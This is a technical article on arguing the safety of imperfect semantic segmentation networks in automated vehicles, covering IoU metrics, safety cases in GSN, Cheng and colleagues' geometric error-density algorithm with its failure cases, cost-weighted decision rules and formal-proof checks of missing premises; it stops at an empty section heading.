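# Safety Arguments for Imperfect Image Segmentation in Automated Driving

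## Semantic segmentation, safety cases and the problem of imperfect output

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky. Developers of automated vehicles use neural networks for this, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large number of internal values to example images. No such network gets every pixel right, so a company that wants to use one on the road has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe despite these errors. Engineers have tried to support that argument with geometry, formal proof, statistics on test images, simulation and accident records, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

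### From the camera to the brakes

The network receives a camera image, a grid of pixels with three colour values each. For every pixel, it returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write this as a function that maps an image and a pixel position (i, j) to a vector of scores (v₁, …, vₙ), where n is the number of classes. For Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street scenes, n is more than 30. An image of 1,000 by 500 pixels requires half a million classifications, which together form a mask, a picture of the same size with one class per pixel.

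The network has to pick a class from its list even for an object that is not on it. According to Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a network trained on images that predate electric scooters would generally label their riders as pedestrians. A mask also does not separate objects of the same class, as the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out. Two pedestrians walking side by side can therefore merge into one region. Object detectors, another common kind of perception network, separate them by outputting a box for each object. Much of the safety research concerns detectors, and its results do not automatically hold for masks.

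Other software then uses the mask. Cheng and colleagues mention its use in detecting free space, meaning the drivable ground ahead, and in identifying road boundaries. The vehicle may combine these results with readings from radar and from lidar, which measures distances by laser. Software called the planner uses the combined data to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering and braking. A wrong pixel causes harm only if the error persists through each of these steps and changes what the vehicle does.

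Perception also helps determine whether the vehicle should be driving itself at all. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. For example, BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the case used in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how perception software can misjudge whether the vehicle is within its ODD. Even without missing an obstacle, the software can create danger by wrongly classifying a road as suitable for hands-off driving, so that the function switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel where someone still needs to steer.

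### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, testers compare it with the ground truth, the labels that people or a simulator have made for the same image. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted class matches the ground truth. Intersection over union (IoU) takes one class at a time and divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas by their combined area:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of pixels in the class that the model labels correctly, FP is the number of pixels outside the class that it assigns to the class, and FN is the number of pixels in the class that it assigns to another class. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

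A grid of twenty pixels is enough to see the difference. S stands for sky, R for road and P for pedestrian.

```
Ground truth      Prediction

S S S S S         S S S S S
R R P R R         R R R R R
R R P R R         R R P R R
R R R R R         R R R R R
```

The network has labelled the pedestrian's upper half as road. Pixel accuracy is 19/20, or 95%. The pedestrian IoU is 50%, because the overlap is one pixel and the combined area is two. The road IoU is 13/14, about 93%, and the sky IoU is 100%, which gives an mIoU of about 81%. If the network had labelled the whole pedestrian as road, pixel accuracy would still be 90%, but the pedestrian IoU would drop to zero and the mIoU to about 62%.

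*Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that high pixel accuracy does not necessarily mean good segmentation. Sky and road fill much of a street image and are comparatively easy to segment. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) reports that one model scored an IoU of 96.5% for sky and 49.8% for people in a deliberately hard test on scenes unlike those in its training data. These scores are not typical of a production system, but they illustrate how a high average can hide poor performance on people.

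IoU can mislead too. Testers commonly add up the pixels of a whole test set before dividing, and *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) notes that this favours objects that cover much of the image. Suppose a test set contains eleven pedestrians, one close to the camera who covers 20,000 pixels and ten farther away who cover 400 each. A network that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other ten gets 20,000/24,000, an IoU of 83%. The paper therefore adds a second score, which weights each pixel by the average object size in its class divided by the size of the object it belongs to. Every pedestrian then counts equally, and the same network scores 1/11, or 9%, which far better reflects that it missed ten of the eleven people. The second score still ignores where pedestrians stand, so one on the far pavement counts as much as one directly in front of the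 car.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is what the developer wants a regulator or assessor to accept, for example that a shuttle bus is acceptably safe on its route. The evidence consists of test reports, analyses and field records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. A pixel accuracy of 95% does not by itself support any conclusion about collisions, so the argument has to supply the steps between them.

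Many engineers draw this reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format from the University of York that dates from the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a publication of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England, defines the shapes. A small case for the shuttle's segmentation network might look like this:

| Element | Shape | Text in the example |
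|---|---|---|
| Top goal | Rectangle | Segmentation errors create no unacceptable risk of collision on the route |
| Context | Rounded box | The ODD: one fixed route, daylight, up to 30 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately over errors that the case dismisses as harmless and over all others |
| First sub-goal | Rectangle | The dismissed errors cannot lead to a collision |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The planner keeps half a metre from every perceived object |
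| Second sub-goal | Rectangle | All other errors are rare enough |
| Solution | Circle | Test report on labelled images from the route |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from the top goal to the strategy, from the strategy to both sub-goals, and from the second sub-goal to the test report. Lines with hollow arrowheads attach the context to the top goal and the assumption to the first sub-goal. Nothing supports the first sub-goal yet, so the author would mark it as undeveloped with a hollow diamond underneath.

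The solid arrows represent a further claim, that the top goal is true if both sub-goals are true. A reviewer can accept both sub-goals and still reject that step. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, so somebody should check the half metre against the actual planner. SCSC states that the use of GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument", but the notation makes the weak places easier to find and to argue about.

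A safety case for a vehicle with a perception network needs an extra step in its argument, because the claim that matters is about the vehicle while most of the evidence is about one component. *The missing link* (2021) offers an argument template for connecting the two, since several earlier safety-case patterns had stayed at a high level or treated the component on its own. In the shuttle example, the top goal in the table would be only one sub-goal in the safety case for the whole bus.

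### Why "every pixel right" does not work

The simplest requirement on the network would be that it predicts every pixel correctly. Cheng and colleagues state this requirement formally and conclude that no network meets it, so a developer who equates safety with correct pixels can never produce evidence of safety. Better training reduces the errors but does not solve this problem. Werling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a much weaker requirement, that the vehicle detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. They write that no current perception system can satisfy it "with probability 1", and that intensive testing will always reveal violations.

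The ground truth also contains errors. Even a careful human labeller struggles to place the exact border between a pedestrian and the background, and Abrecht and colleagues call perfect labelling "an elusive goal". Some of the pixels that count as wrong in a test probably lie on borders where the correct label is debatable, such as the edge of a coat sleeve.

So a workable safety case has to allow some errors and justify which ones. A maximum percentage of wrong pixels is not an adequate criterion, because it ignores where the errors are. Suppose two images of 1,000 by 500 pixels each contain a pedestrian who covers 4,000 pixels. In the first, the network labels the pedestrian correctly but mislabels 4,000 scattered sky pixels as building. In the second, it labels the sky correctly but mislabels the whole pedestrian as road. Both masks have 496,000 of 500,000 pixels correct, an accuracy of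 99.2%. A planner using the first mask can steer around the pedestrian, but the second mask shows open road where the pedestrian is standing.

IoU distinguishes these two masks on a single image, because the pedestrian class scores zero in the second. But across a test set with thousands of pedestrians, one complete miss barely changes the score.

Cheng and colleagues give a less artificial pair of masks, both produced by a fairly simple network they trained on Cityscapes. One had a pixel accuracy of about 0.86 and the other about 0.84. They applied their own rule, which disregards certain errors and looks for dense clusters among the rest. The rule flagged the more accurate mask as unsafe and passed the less accurate one. This shows that ranking masks by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by a reasonable notion of danger, though two images are not enough to show that their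 rule tracks real danger.

The type of segmentation error matters as well as its location. Abrecht and colleagues point out that classifying a person as road is more critical than classifying a bus as a truck. Neither pixel accuracy nor the usual training objective reflects this difference. Research on object detectors suggests that conventional scores can either overstate or understate safety. *EPSM* (2025) warns that systems with high conventional scores may still make errors that lead to severe accidents, while *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies 70% to 84% of missed objects as "safe" by one of its measures.

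### Harm without a fault

A network can label a pedestrian as road even when the camera, chip and code are all working as designed. Safety engineers call the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, a performance limit that can cause harm although nothing is broken. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a stop sign whose design was absent from the training images. The unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, the network fails to recognise it, and the vehicle may drive on. If the network happens to confuse the sign with another one that requires stopping, the vehicle may still stop, in which case the perception error creates no hazard.

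The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for faults and functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines its terms. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, including gaps in the specification. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both approaches to AI components. It leaves the safety argument to each project, on the grounds that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements.

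That leaves the developer to decide how to judge a mask. An evaluation function compares a prediction with the ground truth and returns a verdict or score that serves as safety evidence. Pixel accuracy can be used as an evaluation function, but it is a poor one because it counts all pixels equally. A safety-aware metric is an evaluation function that weighs errors by their possible harm. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), which deals with object detectors, holds that such arguments can be mathematically rigorous if someone supplies the definition of safety and the evaluation function. The arguments therefore depend heavily on both. Because the function needs ground truth, developers can apply it to labelled test images but not directly to what the camera records on an ordinary drive.

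Anyone who builds or reviews such a case faces three questions. The first is which errors are harmless, which depends on their size and location in the real scene and on how much room the planner leaves around objects. The second is how often the other errors occur. Test images only sample the ODD, and Abrecht and colleagues caution that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent milder ones. The third is how the rest of the vehicle responds to an error. Werling and colleagues describe a design that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian, so a miss by the camera alone does not prevent the stop. In a vehicle that relies on one camera, the planner cannot react to the pedestrian until the system detects them in a later image.

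## The geometric case for ignoring some pixel errors

A developer who wants to dismiss some segmentation errors as harmless can start with how large the mislabelled patch would be in the real street and where it would lie relative to the car. Cheng and colleagues, two of them at the car-parts supplier DENSO and one at the Technical University of Munich, presented a geometric argument of this kind at an IEEE conference on AI testing in 2021. They propose three principles for deciding which errors to ignore, and an algorithm that applies them to a labelled test image and returns either "safe" or "unsafe".

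### The principles

One principle is that a small cluster of wrong pixels corresponds to a small physical object. To put a number on this, Cheng and colleagues take a camera with 1,080 rows of pixels and assume that an object 10 metres tall fills the picture from top to bottom at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, one pixel covers

10 m / 1,080 ≈ 0.0093 m

or about 0.93 cm. At 25 metres it covers about 0.46 cm. They set 50 metres as the longest distance at which a wrong decision may affect safety, which makes the calculation conservative, because the same number of pixels covers less of any nearer object. If the safety specification lets the vehicle ignore objects under a centimetre, one wrong pixel is harmless.

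The figure depends on the camera. In general,

size covered by one pixel = distance / focal length in pixels

and the assumed camera has a focal length of 5,400 pixels, since 50 m / 5,400 is 0.93 cm. That is a narrow view, about 11 degrees from top to bottom. A camera with the same number of rows that takes in twice the height would cover 1.9 cm per pixel at 50 metres. So would the original camera at 100 metres, a distance that matters on a motorway. A developer would therefore have to redo the calculation for each camera and each ODD.

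The network may give a pixel on an object's outline the class from the other side of the border. This error may not affect safety if the planner keeps a large enough safety buffer, the extra distance it leaves around every perceived object. For example, if the mask cuts two centimetres off a pedestrian's sleeve and the planner keeps half a metre away from what it perceives, the car passes the real sleeve at 48 centimetres.

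The remaining principle is that errors matter more in the part of the image where the car is about to drive. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with three pictures, each with five wrong pixels. They rank the picture without a dense cluster as the least critical, the one with a cluster away from the car's planned path as more critical, and the one with a cluster inside that path as the most critical.

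These principles depend on a specification that ignores small objects and a planner with a known buffer. The developer of the network may not control either.

### From principles to an algorithm

The algorithm starts from an error map, a grid the same size as the image that marks each pixel as right or wrong. It first deletes every error outside a critical region, which the developer defines in advance. This goes further than the principle behind it, which merely gives more weight to errors inside the region. Cheng and colleagues allow this only where the safety principles specify that errors outside the region never have an effect.

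Next, the algorithm deletes border errors. It removes a wrong pixel from the error map if the pixel lies on a border in the ground truth and the network has given it the class of one of its eight neighbours. For example, where a pedestrian's shoulder meets the road behind it, the algorithm deletes the error if the network labels an edge pixel of the shoulder as road, but keeps it if the label is sky. The tolerance is about one pixel on each side of the border.

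The last step is to search for places where the remaining errors are dense. The algorithm slides a square window across the map and divides the number of wrong pixels in the window by its total number of pixels. If this error density reaches a threshold α anywhere, the result is "unsafe". For example, a 5×5-pixel window with eight errors has a density of 8/25, or 0.32, which is unsafe if α is 0.2. The smallest window is k_safe pixels wide, which should match the smallest patch that could matter at the chosen distance.

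Searching with the smallest window alone would miss some dense areas. In this grid, X marks a wrong pixel:

```
X . X
. . .
X . X
```

Every 2×2 window contains one error, a density of 1/4. The whole 3×3 window contains four, a density of 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.4, the grid passes at 2×2 but fails at 3×3. The algorithm therefore also has to rule out violations in all larger windows, and trying each size in turn would be slow.

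Cheng and colleagues avoid most of that work by counting errors. Suppose the map contains 10,000 errors and α is 0.5. Even if a 142×142 window contained all of them, its density would be 10,000/20,164, just under 0.5, so no window of that size or larger can fail. The algorithm can therefore start at 141×141. Suppose the worst window of that size contains 1,000 errors. Any smaller window fits inside a 141×141 window, so it cannot contain more than 1,000 errors. A 45×45 window with 1,000 errors would have a density of 0.494. This rules out failures at every size from 45×45 to 141×141, so the algorithm searches 44×44 next.

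We can continue the example with invented counts. If the worst 44×44 window contained 300 errors, every size down to 25 would pass, and the search would move to 24×24. If the worst window there contained 150, every size down to 18 would pass. With k_safe at 20, the search would return "safe" after trying three sizes instead of 122.

The window shrinks every round. If the worst window of side k passes, its error count C satisfies C/k² < α. The next side is at most √(C/α), which is smaller than k. Cheng and colleagues use this to prove that the search ends. A result of "safe" then guarantees that no square window of side k_safe or more reaches the threshold. This guarantee covers only the error map. A formal proof extending it to collisions would have to state further premises about the region, the buffer and both settings.

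The algorithm can also indicate how bad a violation is by returning either the side length of the window that failed or the highest density in any window. To find the highest density, it has to keep searching after the first failure.

### The demonstration on Cityscapes

Cheng and colleagues tried the algorithm on Cityscapes images with a small U-Net, a common design for segmentation networks. They trained it with the usual equal weighting of all pixels. The critical region was a block at the bottom centre of the image, covering 70% of the image's height and 60% of its width. They set k_safe to 20 pixels and α to 0.5. The two masks mentioned earlier come from this test. The one with an accuracy of about 0.86 failed, and the one with about 0.84 passed.

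The critical region covers 42% of the image, so the algorithm deletes all errors in the other 58% before it looks for clusters. A mask with most of its errors on buildings and trees at the sides can therefore have low accuracy and still pass.

Cheng and colleagues do not compare the verdicts with an independent measure of danger, and they do not explain either setting. With the camera from the 50-metre calculation, a 20-pixel window is about 19 cm wide, which is a sensible size for the smallest object that matters. But they do not derive the 20 from a physical size, and with a different camera or image size, 20 pixels would cover a different width.

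### Harder scenes

The scenes below are hypothetical, and the figures are new calculations, not results from Cheng and colleagues. Unless stated otherwise, they use the camera from the 50-metre calculation, a 20-pixel window and a threshold of 0.5.

Take a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres tall, standing 50 metres ahead in the middle of the critical region. The network labels the whole person as road. Whether the algorithm notices depends on the resolution of the image:

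| Image height | One pixel at 50 m | Pedestrian in pixels | Side of the window at 50 m | Highest error density | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 rows | 0.93 cm | 54 × 194 | 0.19 m | 1.00 | Unsafe |
| 128 rows | 7.8 cm | 6.4 × 23 | 1.56 m | 0.32 | Safe |

At 128 rows, the missed pedestrian covers 6.4 of the window's 20 columns, and larger windows dilute the error further. Deleting the border errors removes one pixel from each side, which lowers the error density to about 0.22. The algorithm would accept a complete miss of this pedestrian at any distance beyond about 27 metres.

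The demonstration may have used images only 128 rows high. Cheng and colleagues do not state their image size, but they write that their implementation closely follows TensorFlow's *Image segmentation*, a programming tutorial that shrinks every picture to 128 by 128 pixels. Cityscapes images are twice as wide as they are high, so squeezing them into a square would make the pedestrian even narrower.

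Cheng and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote, where they remark that the window need not be square and that a k×4k shape would suit thin objects such as pedestrians. At 128 rows, a window 5 pixels wide and 20 tall would fit inside the missed pedestrian and trigger the alarm. A window 20 pixels wide and 80 tall would do worse than the square, with a density of about 0.09, so the tall shape helps only if the window is also narrow enough. A better remedy is to choose the smallest dangerous size in metres and convert it to pixels for each image size. A width of 20 cm at 50 metres is about 22 pixels at 1,080 rows and between two and three at 128.

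The argument fails even at high resolution when most of a person is hidden. Suppose a parked van hides all but an 8-centimetre strip of the pedestrian. At 1,080 rows, the strip is 8.6 pixels wide and gives a density of 0.43, so the algorithm passes a mask that misses it completely, even though the strip belongs to a full-sized person. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, found that such errors are typical. The network they tested on Cityscapes misclassified only people who were partly hidden, such as behind cars or around corners, and mostly overlooked small parts of them. A planner that slows down beside parked vans would still protect the pedestrian, but that protection would come from the planner, not from the size of the error.

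The border principle has a different weakness, which appears when the error is at a pedestrian's feet. A vehicle with one camera can estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe the geometry. On a flat road,

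Z = f × H / y

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the height of the camera above the road, and y the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the foot of the object. Let the camera be 1.5 metres high, with the same focal length of 5,400 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian at 50 metres then appear 162 rows below the horizon. If the mask cuts off the lowest five rows, y falls to 157 and the estimate rises to 51.6 metres.

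A five-pixel error at the pedestrian's feet makes the pedestrian appear about 1.6 metres further away, whereas the same error at the shoulder would have moved the outline by less than 5 cm. A half-metre buffer absorbs the sideways error but not the error in distance, and the algorithm does not distinguish between them. It deletes one of the five missing rows at the feet as a border error, and the other four pass because they give a density of only 0.2. Even ten missing rows would pass, although they would make the pedestrian appear 3.3 metres too far away.

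The distance error shrinks quickly as the car approaches. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, notes that this error grows with the square of the distance, even if the camera's internal calibration is perfect. At 25 metres, the same five-row error shifts the pedestrian's estimated position by only 0.4 metres.

Vehicles can also measure distance in other ways. Stein and colleagues trace most of the range error to three causes: misplacing the object's bottom edge, misplacing the horizon and assuming that an uneven road is flat. They propose to measure an object's width or height over several images, smooth the result, and infer the distance from how large the object looks. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, computes the time until contact directly from the size and position of other vehicles in the image. Lidar and radar measure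 distance without using the mask.

Estimating distance from apparent size also has problems when the object is a person. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) estimates a pedestrian's distance by multiplying the focal length by an assumed height of 1.83 metres, then dividing by the height of the detection box in pixels. If the same method were applied to a mask that missed five rows of pixels at the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away, the estimate would still be off by about 1.3 metres. It would place a child 1.2 metres tall at 76 metres instead of 50.

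A planner that relies on foot points must already allow for large errors along the road. An uncorrected camera tilt of 0.05 degrees shifts the horizon by five rows, which has the same effect on the estimate as the missing feet. The border principle can therefore still hold in this case, but only with separate sideways and forward buffers. The forward buffer has to match how the vehicle measures distance.

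Both the density search and the border rule can miss thin obstacles. Suppose a chain 3 cm thick hangs across the road 50 metres ahead and the network labels it as road. The chain is about 3.2 pixels thick, so it covers 16% of a 20-pixel window and the mask passes the density search. Border deletion removes the top and bottom rows, which leaves little more than one row of errors. Any object up to two pixels thick disappears from the error map, however long it is.

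With these settings, a missed chain triggers the alarm only within about 14 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in one second. A tall window would not help, because the chain runs sideways. A check for long connected runs of wrong pixels would suit chains better. Driverless cars have hit chains across roads.

The fixed critical region can also exclude a pedestrian who may soon be in the vehicle's path. Suppose a shuttle bus is driving at 30 km/h, and its camera has the same focal length and an image twice as wide as it is high. At 20 metres, the image covers a width of 8 metres, and a region with 60% of that width reaches 2.4 metres to either side of the centre. A pedestrian 3 metres to the side is outside the region, so the algorithm deletes any error on that person. The bus takes 2.4 seconds to cover the 20 metres. If the pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.5 metres per second, they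 cover 3.6 metres in that time and end up in front of the bus. The error matters because the bus could have stopped in about 11 metres, assuming a half-second delay and moderate braking.

A fixed block of the image also covers less of the street at short range, so the margin for people at the side is smallest just in front of the vehicle. A region drawn from the planned path, with a margin for how far people can walk, would avoid this. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about how people will move when measuring which of them a detector must not miss, and *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) weights IoU by the relevance of each pixel.

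### Which way the error goes

Cheng and colleagues give all class mix-ups equal weight and invite readers to add their own weights. Equal weighting matters most when the network confuses people with road. If it labels the edge of a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian looks smaller and the planner may pass too close. If it labels a strip of road as pedestrian, the planner leaves more room than necessary. The algorithm deletes both errors at the border and counts both equally inside a cluster. A more cautious version could ignore only the errors that make a person look larger or closer.

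The three researchers who developed the algorithm have since applied similar ideas to object detectors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores a predicted box by whether it covers the real object as seen from the car and whether it places the object too far away. In simulation, this score alone correlated with the collision rate about as strongly as a standard detection score did (0.814 against 0.806), but the average of the two correlated more strongly (0.925). This supports counting direction alongside ordinary accuracy, though a result for boxes does not establish the same for masks.

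Ignoring every error that enlarges a person would also be a mistake, because a car that brakes hard for an imaginary pedestrian can be hit from behind. Chan and colleagues measured this trade-off on segmentation masks. They point out that the usual rule, picking the most probable class for each pixel, is best only if mistaking a person for road is no worse than mistaking road for a person, and likewise for every other pair of classes. When some confusions are worse than others, the best choice is the class with the lowest expected loss.

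For example, suppose a pixel has a 98% probability of being road and a 2% probability of being a person. The usual rule picks the more likely class, road. Now suppose the penalty is 100 for missing a person and 1 for falsely detecting one. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for choosing road and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for choosing person, so a rule that minimizes the expected penalty labels the pixel as person.

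Chan and colleagues applied three sets of costs to the DeepLabv3+ network without retraining it. The results below are for people in the part of the Cityscapes images that road usually occupies. Precision is the share of pixels labelled as person that are correct, and recall is the share of true person pixels that the network labels as person.

| Costs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all confusions | 89.87% | 94.98% |
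| Priority to people and other road users | 41.12% | 99.81% |
| Priority to the car's passengers | 93.88% | 70.07% |

Putting road users first cut the share of missed person pixels from about 5% to 0.2%, but raised the number of false ones from about 11 to about 143 per 100 true person pixels. A car using that mask would presumably often brake when the road is empty. The penalties for each kind of mix-up were rough choices for illustration, and the experiment did not include a planner, so it doesn't show which balance is best. Chan and colleagues also argue that no neutral option exists, since the usual rule already implies a set of penalties. An evaluation function that counts all mix-ups equally implies one too.

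Developers can also build such preferences into training. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A common variant multiplies the loss at each pixel by a weight for its true class. *RAHF-Net* (2026), a recent network that combines camera and lidar data, uses this variant because road and building pixels far outnumber those of pedestrians and signs. A high weight for pedestrians penalizes missing one more than falsely detecting one, but it does not distinguish between labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist and as road.

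*Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a table that assigns a severity to every pair of true and predicted classes. The loss at a pixel is the sum of each class's predicted probability times the severity of confusing that class with the true one. Suppose a pixel belongs to a car. One network gives it a 60% probability of car and 40% of bus, and another gives it 60% car and 40% road. Cross-entropy is the same for both. If confusing a car with a bus has a severity of 1 and confusing it with road has a severity of 10, the severity-weighted loss is 0.4 for the first network and 4 for the second. The table need not be symmetric, so labelling a person as road can have a higher severity than labelling road as a person.

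On Cityscapes, this training raised the IoU for people from 62.8% to as much as 87.6% with SegNet, an older network. Simple weights for groups of important classes already reached 84.1%, so most of that gain does not depend on the severity table. But the simple weights lowered the IoU for motorcycles from 35.8% to 22.2%, while the severity table raised it to as much as 42.0%. Cheng and colleagues object that this approach still treats pixels one by one and ignores whether errors cluster or lie in the car's path.

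Evidence from a different application suggests that the network with the best average accuracy may not make the fewest dangerous errors. In *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) tested networks intended to guide blind pedestrians. They measured how often the networks labelled road pixels as pavement, the error that could lead someone into traffic. One network had the best mIoU, 0.715, but another had the lowest rate of this error, 7.9%. They also warn that even a small error at the border between road and pavement may be critical, because the user walks right beside it. The same would be true of a vehicle that drives close to a kerb, and there the border principle holds only if the planner also keeps a buffer from the edge of the road.

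Cheng and colleagues planned to use their algorithm in training and as a check during driving, with other sensors standing in for the ground truth, but other researchers do not seem to have adopted the complete algorithm. Class severity has been taken up more widely. *IDD-AW* (2023), a collection of street scenes in bad weather, introduced Safe-mIoU, which penalizes confusions involving important classes according to how closely the classes are related. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes* (Shaik, 2024) describes a contest that used this metric. Safe-mIoU makes no allowance for errors at borders or in small clusters, so its use provides no evidence on whether those errors are harmless.

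## What the argument assumes: a check by formal proof

A safety argument can be persuasive and still lack a necessary premise. One way to find such gaps is to translate the argument into logic and try to prove its conclusion on a computer. Chih-Hong Cheng, who helped develop the geometric argument, tried this in 2021 with Tobias Schuster and Simon Burton at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Their paper, *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, deals with a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians, but a developer who uses masks needs the same kind of premises.

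### A definition of safe detection

A higher IoU does not always mean a safer prediction. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 60 pixels wide and 180 tall. One detector predicts a 40 by 180 box that leaves out the pedestrian's right side, and another predicts a 90 by 270 box with the pedestrian in the middle. The narrow box has an IoU of 0.67 and the oversized one only 0.44. But a planner that treats everything outside the box as free space could steer into the pedestrian's right side if it used the narrow box. The oversized box covers the whole pedestrian, so the planner would not hit them if it stayed outside that box.

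Cheng, Schuster and Burton therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one. The equivalent for a mask would be that every pixel labelled as pedestrian is also predicted as pedestrian. The definition ignores false alarms, so a detector that drew a box around every entire image would satisfy it, even though it would prevent the car from ever moving.

To meet the definition with an existing detector, they add a step that enlarges every box. The developer measures how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to contain its label, then takes the largest ratio for width and the largest for height. In their example, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times as tall. The car then makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, which more than doubles its area even where the original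 was correct. The step cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

### The missing premises

The goal of the argument is that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian throughout the ODD. Cheng, Schuster and Burton wrote the goal and its premises as logical formulas and checked them with PVS, a theorem prover in which the user chooses the steps and the software accepts only those that follow. The goal did not follow from two premises that seem sufficient: that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training images, and that the training data represents the ODD.

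The trouble is that the measurements concern labels, while the goal concerns people. If a labeller drew a box that cut off an outstretched arm, the enlarged prediction could cover the label but not the arm. The argument therefore also needs the premise that every label covers the real pedestrian. Engineers commonly call the labels "ground truth", which makes this premise easy to overlook. PVS also needed the rule that coverage is transitive, which nobody would dispute. With both additions, the proof works:

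```
In training images:  the enlarged box covers the label
In training images:  the label covers the pedestrian       (added)
For any boxes:       if A covers B and B covers C,
                     then A covers C                       (added)
------------------------------------------------------------------
In training images:  the enlarged box covers the pedestrian

What holds in the training images holds throughout the ODD
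------------------------------------------------------------------
Throughout the ODD:  the enlarged box covers the pedestrian
```

The argument depends most on its premise about training data. Cheng, Schuster and Burton use a version they call "extremely strong": anything that is true of the boxes in all training images is true in all ODD images. In their formula, "anything" includes any rule that assigns a box to an image. One such rule assigns box A to every training image and a different box B to every other image. The premise then implies that this rule assigns box A to every ODD image. That is possible only if the training set already contains every image the car will ever record, so the premise, read literally, is false for any real vehicle.

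They chose this version for simplicity and planned to replace it with a weaker one. The proof needs only a small part of it, that if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in all training images, they also cover them in the ODD. Even that is doubtful, since a single new image that needs a ratio of 2.0 would make it false. Networks also tend to fit their training images better than new ones, so ratios measured on training images are probably too small. Statistical methods can provide a margin that covers a stated share of cases instead of all of them.

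### The same argument for masks

Suppose a developer applies an evaluation function to a set of labelled test images and gets the verdict "safe" for every mask. To conclude that segmentation errors create no hazard anywhere in the ODD, the developer needs at least five premises:

1. The labels are correct. Evidence for this would be a second, independent labelling of a sample of images, plus a search for objects that both labellers overlooked.
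2. The evaluation function is sound, meaning that a "safe" verdict on a mask, given correct labels and a planner that keeps the assumed buffer, implies that the mask creates no hazard. This needs a proof from the geometry of the camera and vehicle or, failing that, a determined search for counterexamples.
3. The planner keeps the assumed buffer. The developer would have to analyse the planner's rules and measure the actual clearance in driving tests, including emergency manoeuvres.
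4. The test images represent the ODD. This needs records of how the developer chose the images, compared with where and when the vehicle will drive.
5. Errors that are harmless in each image stay harmless over successive images. The evidence would come from labelled video and from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it sees next.

A function that compares one mask with one set of labels cannot establish any of these premises by itself. For example, if the labeller and the network overlook the same pedestrian, the mask matches the labels and the function returns "safe". A better design can make the soundness premise true, but no single-image function can test the last premise, because the image does not contain the necessary information.

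A small calculation shows why that premise matters. A car with the camera from the earlier distance examples drives at 50 km/h towards a standing pedestrian and records ten images per second. In one image, the mask is perfect, and the true and estimated distances are both 50 metres. A tenth of a second later, the true distance is 48.6 metres, but the mask has lost five rows at the pedestrian's feet, so the estimate is 50.1 metres. Both masks pass the geometric algorithm. A planner that compared only these two estimates would calculate that the pedestrian was moving away at about the car's speed. Smoothing over more images would reduce the error, but then the safety of the mask would depend on the smoothing, which the algorithm does not test.

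### How correct the labels are

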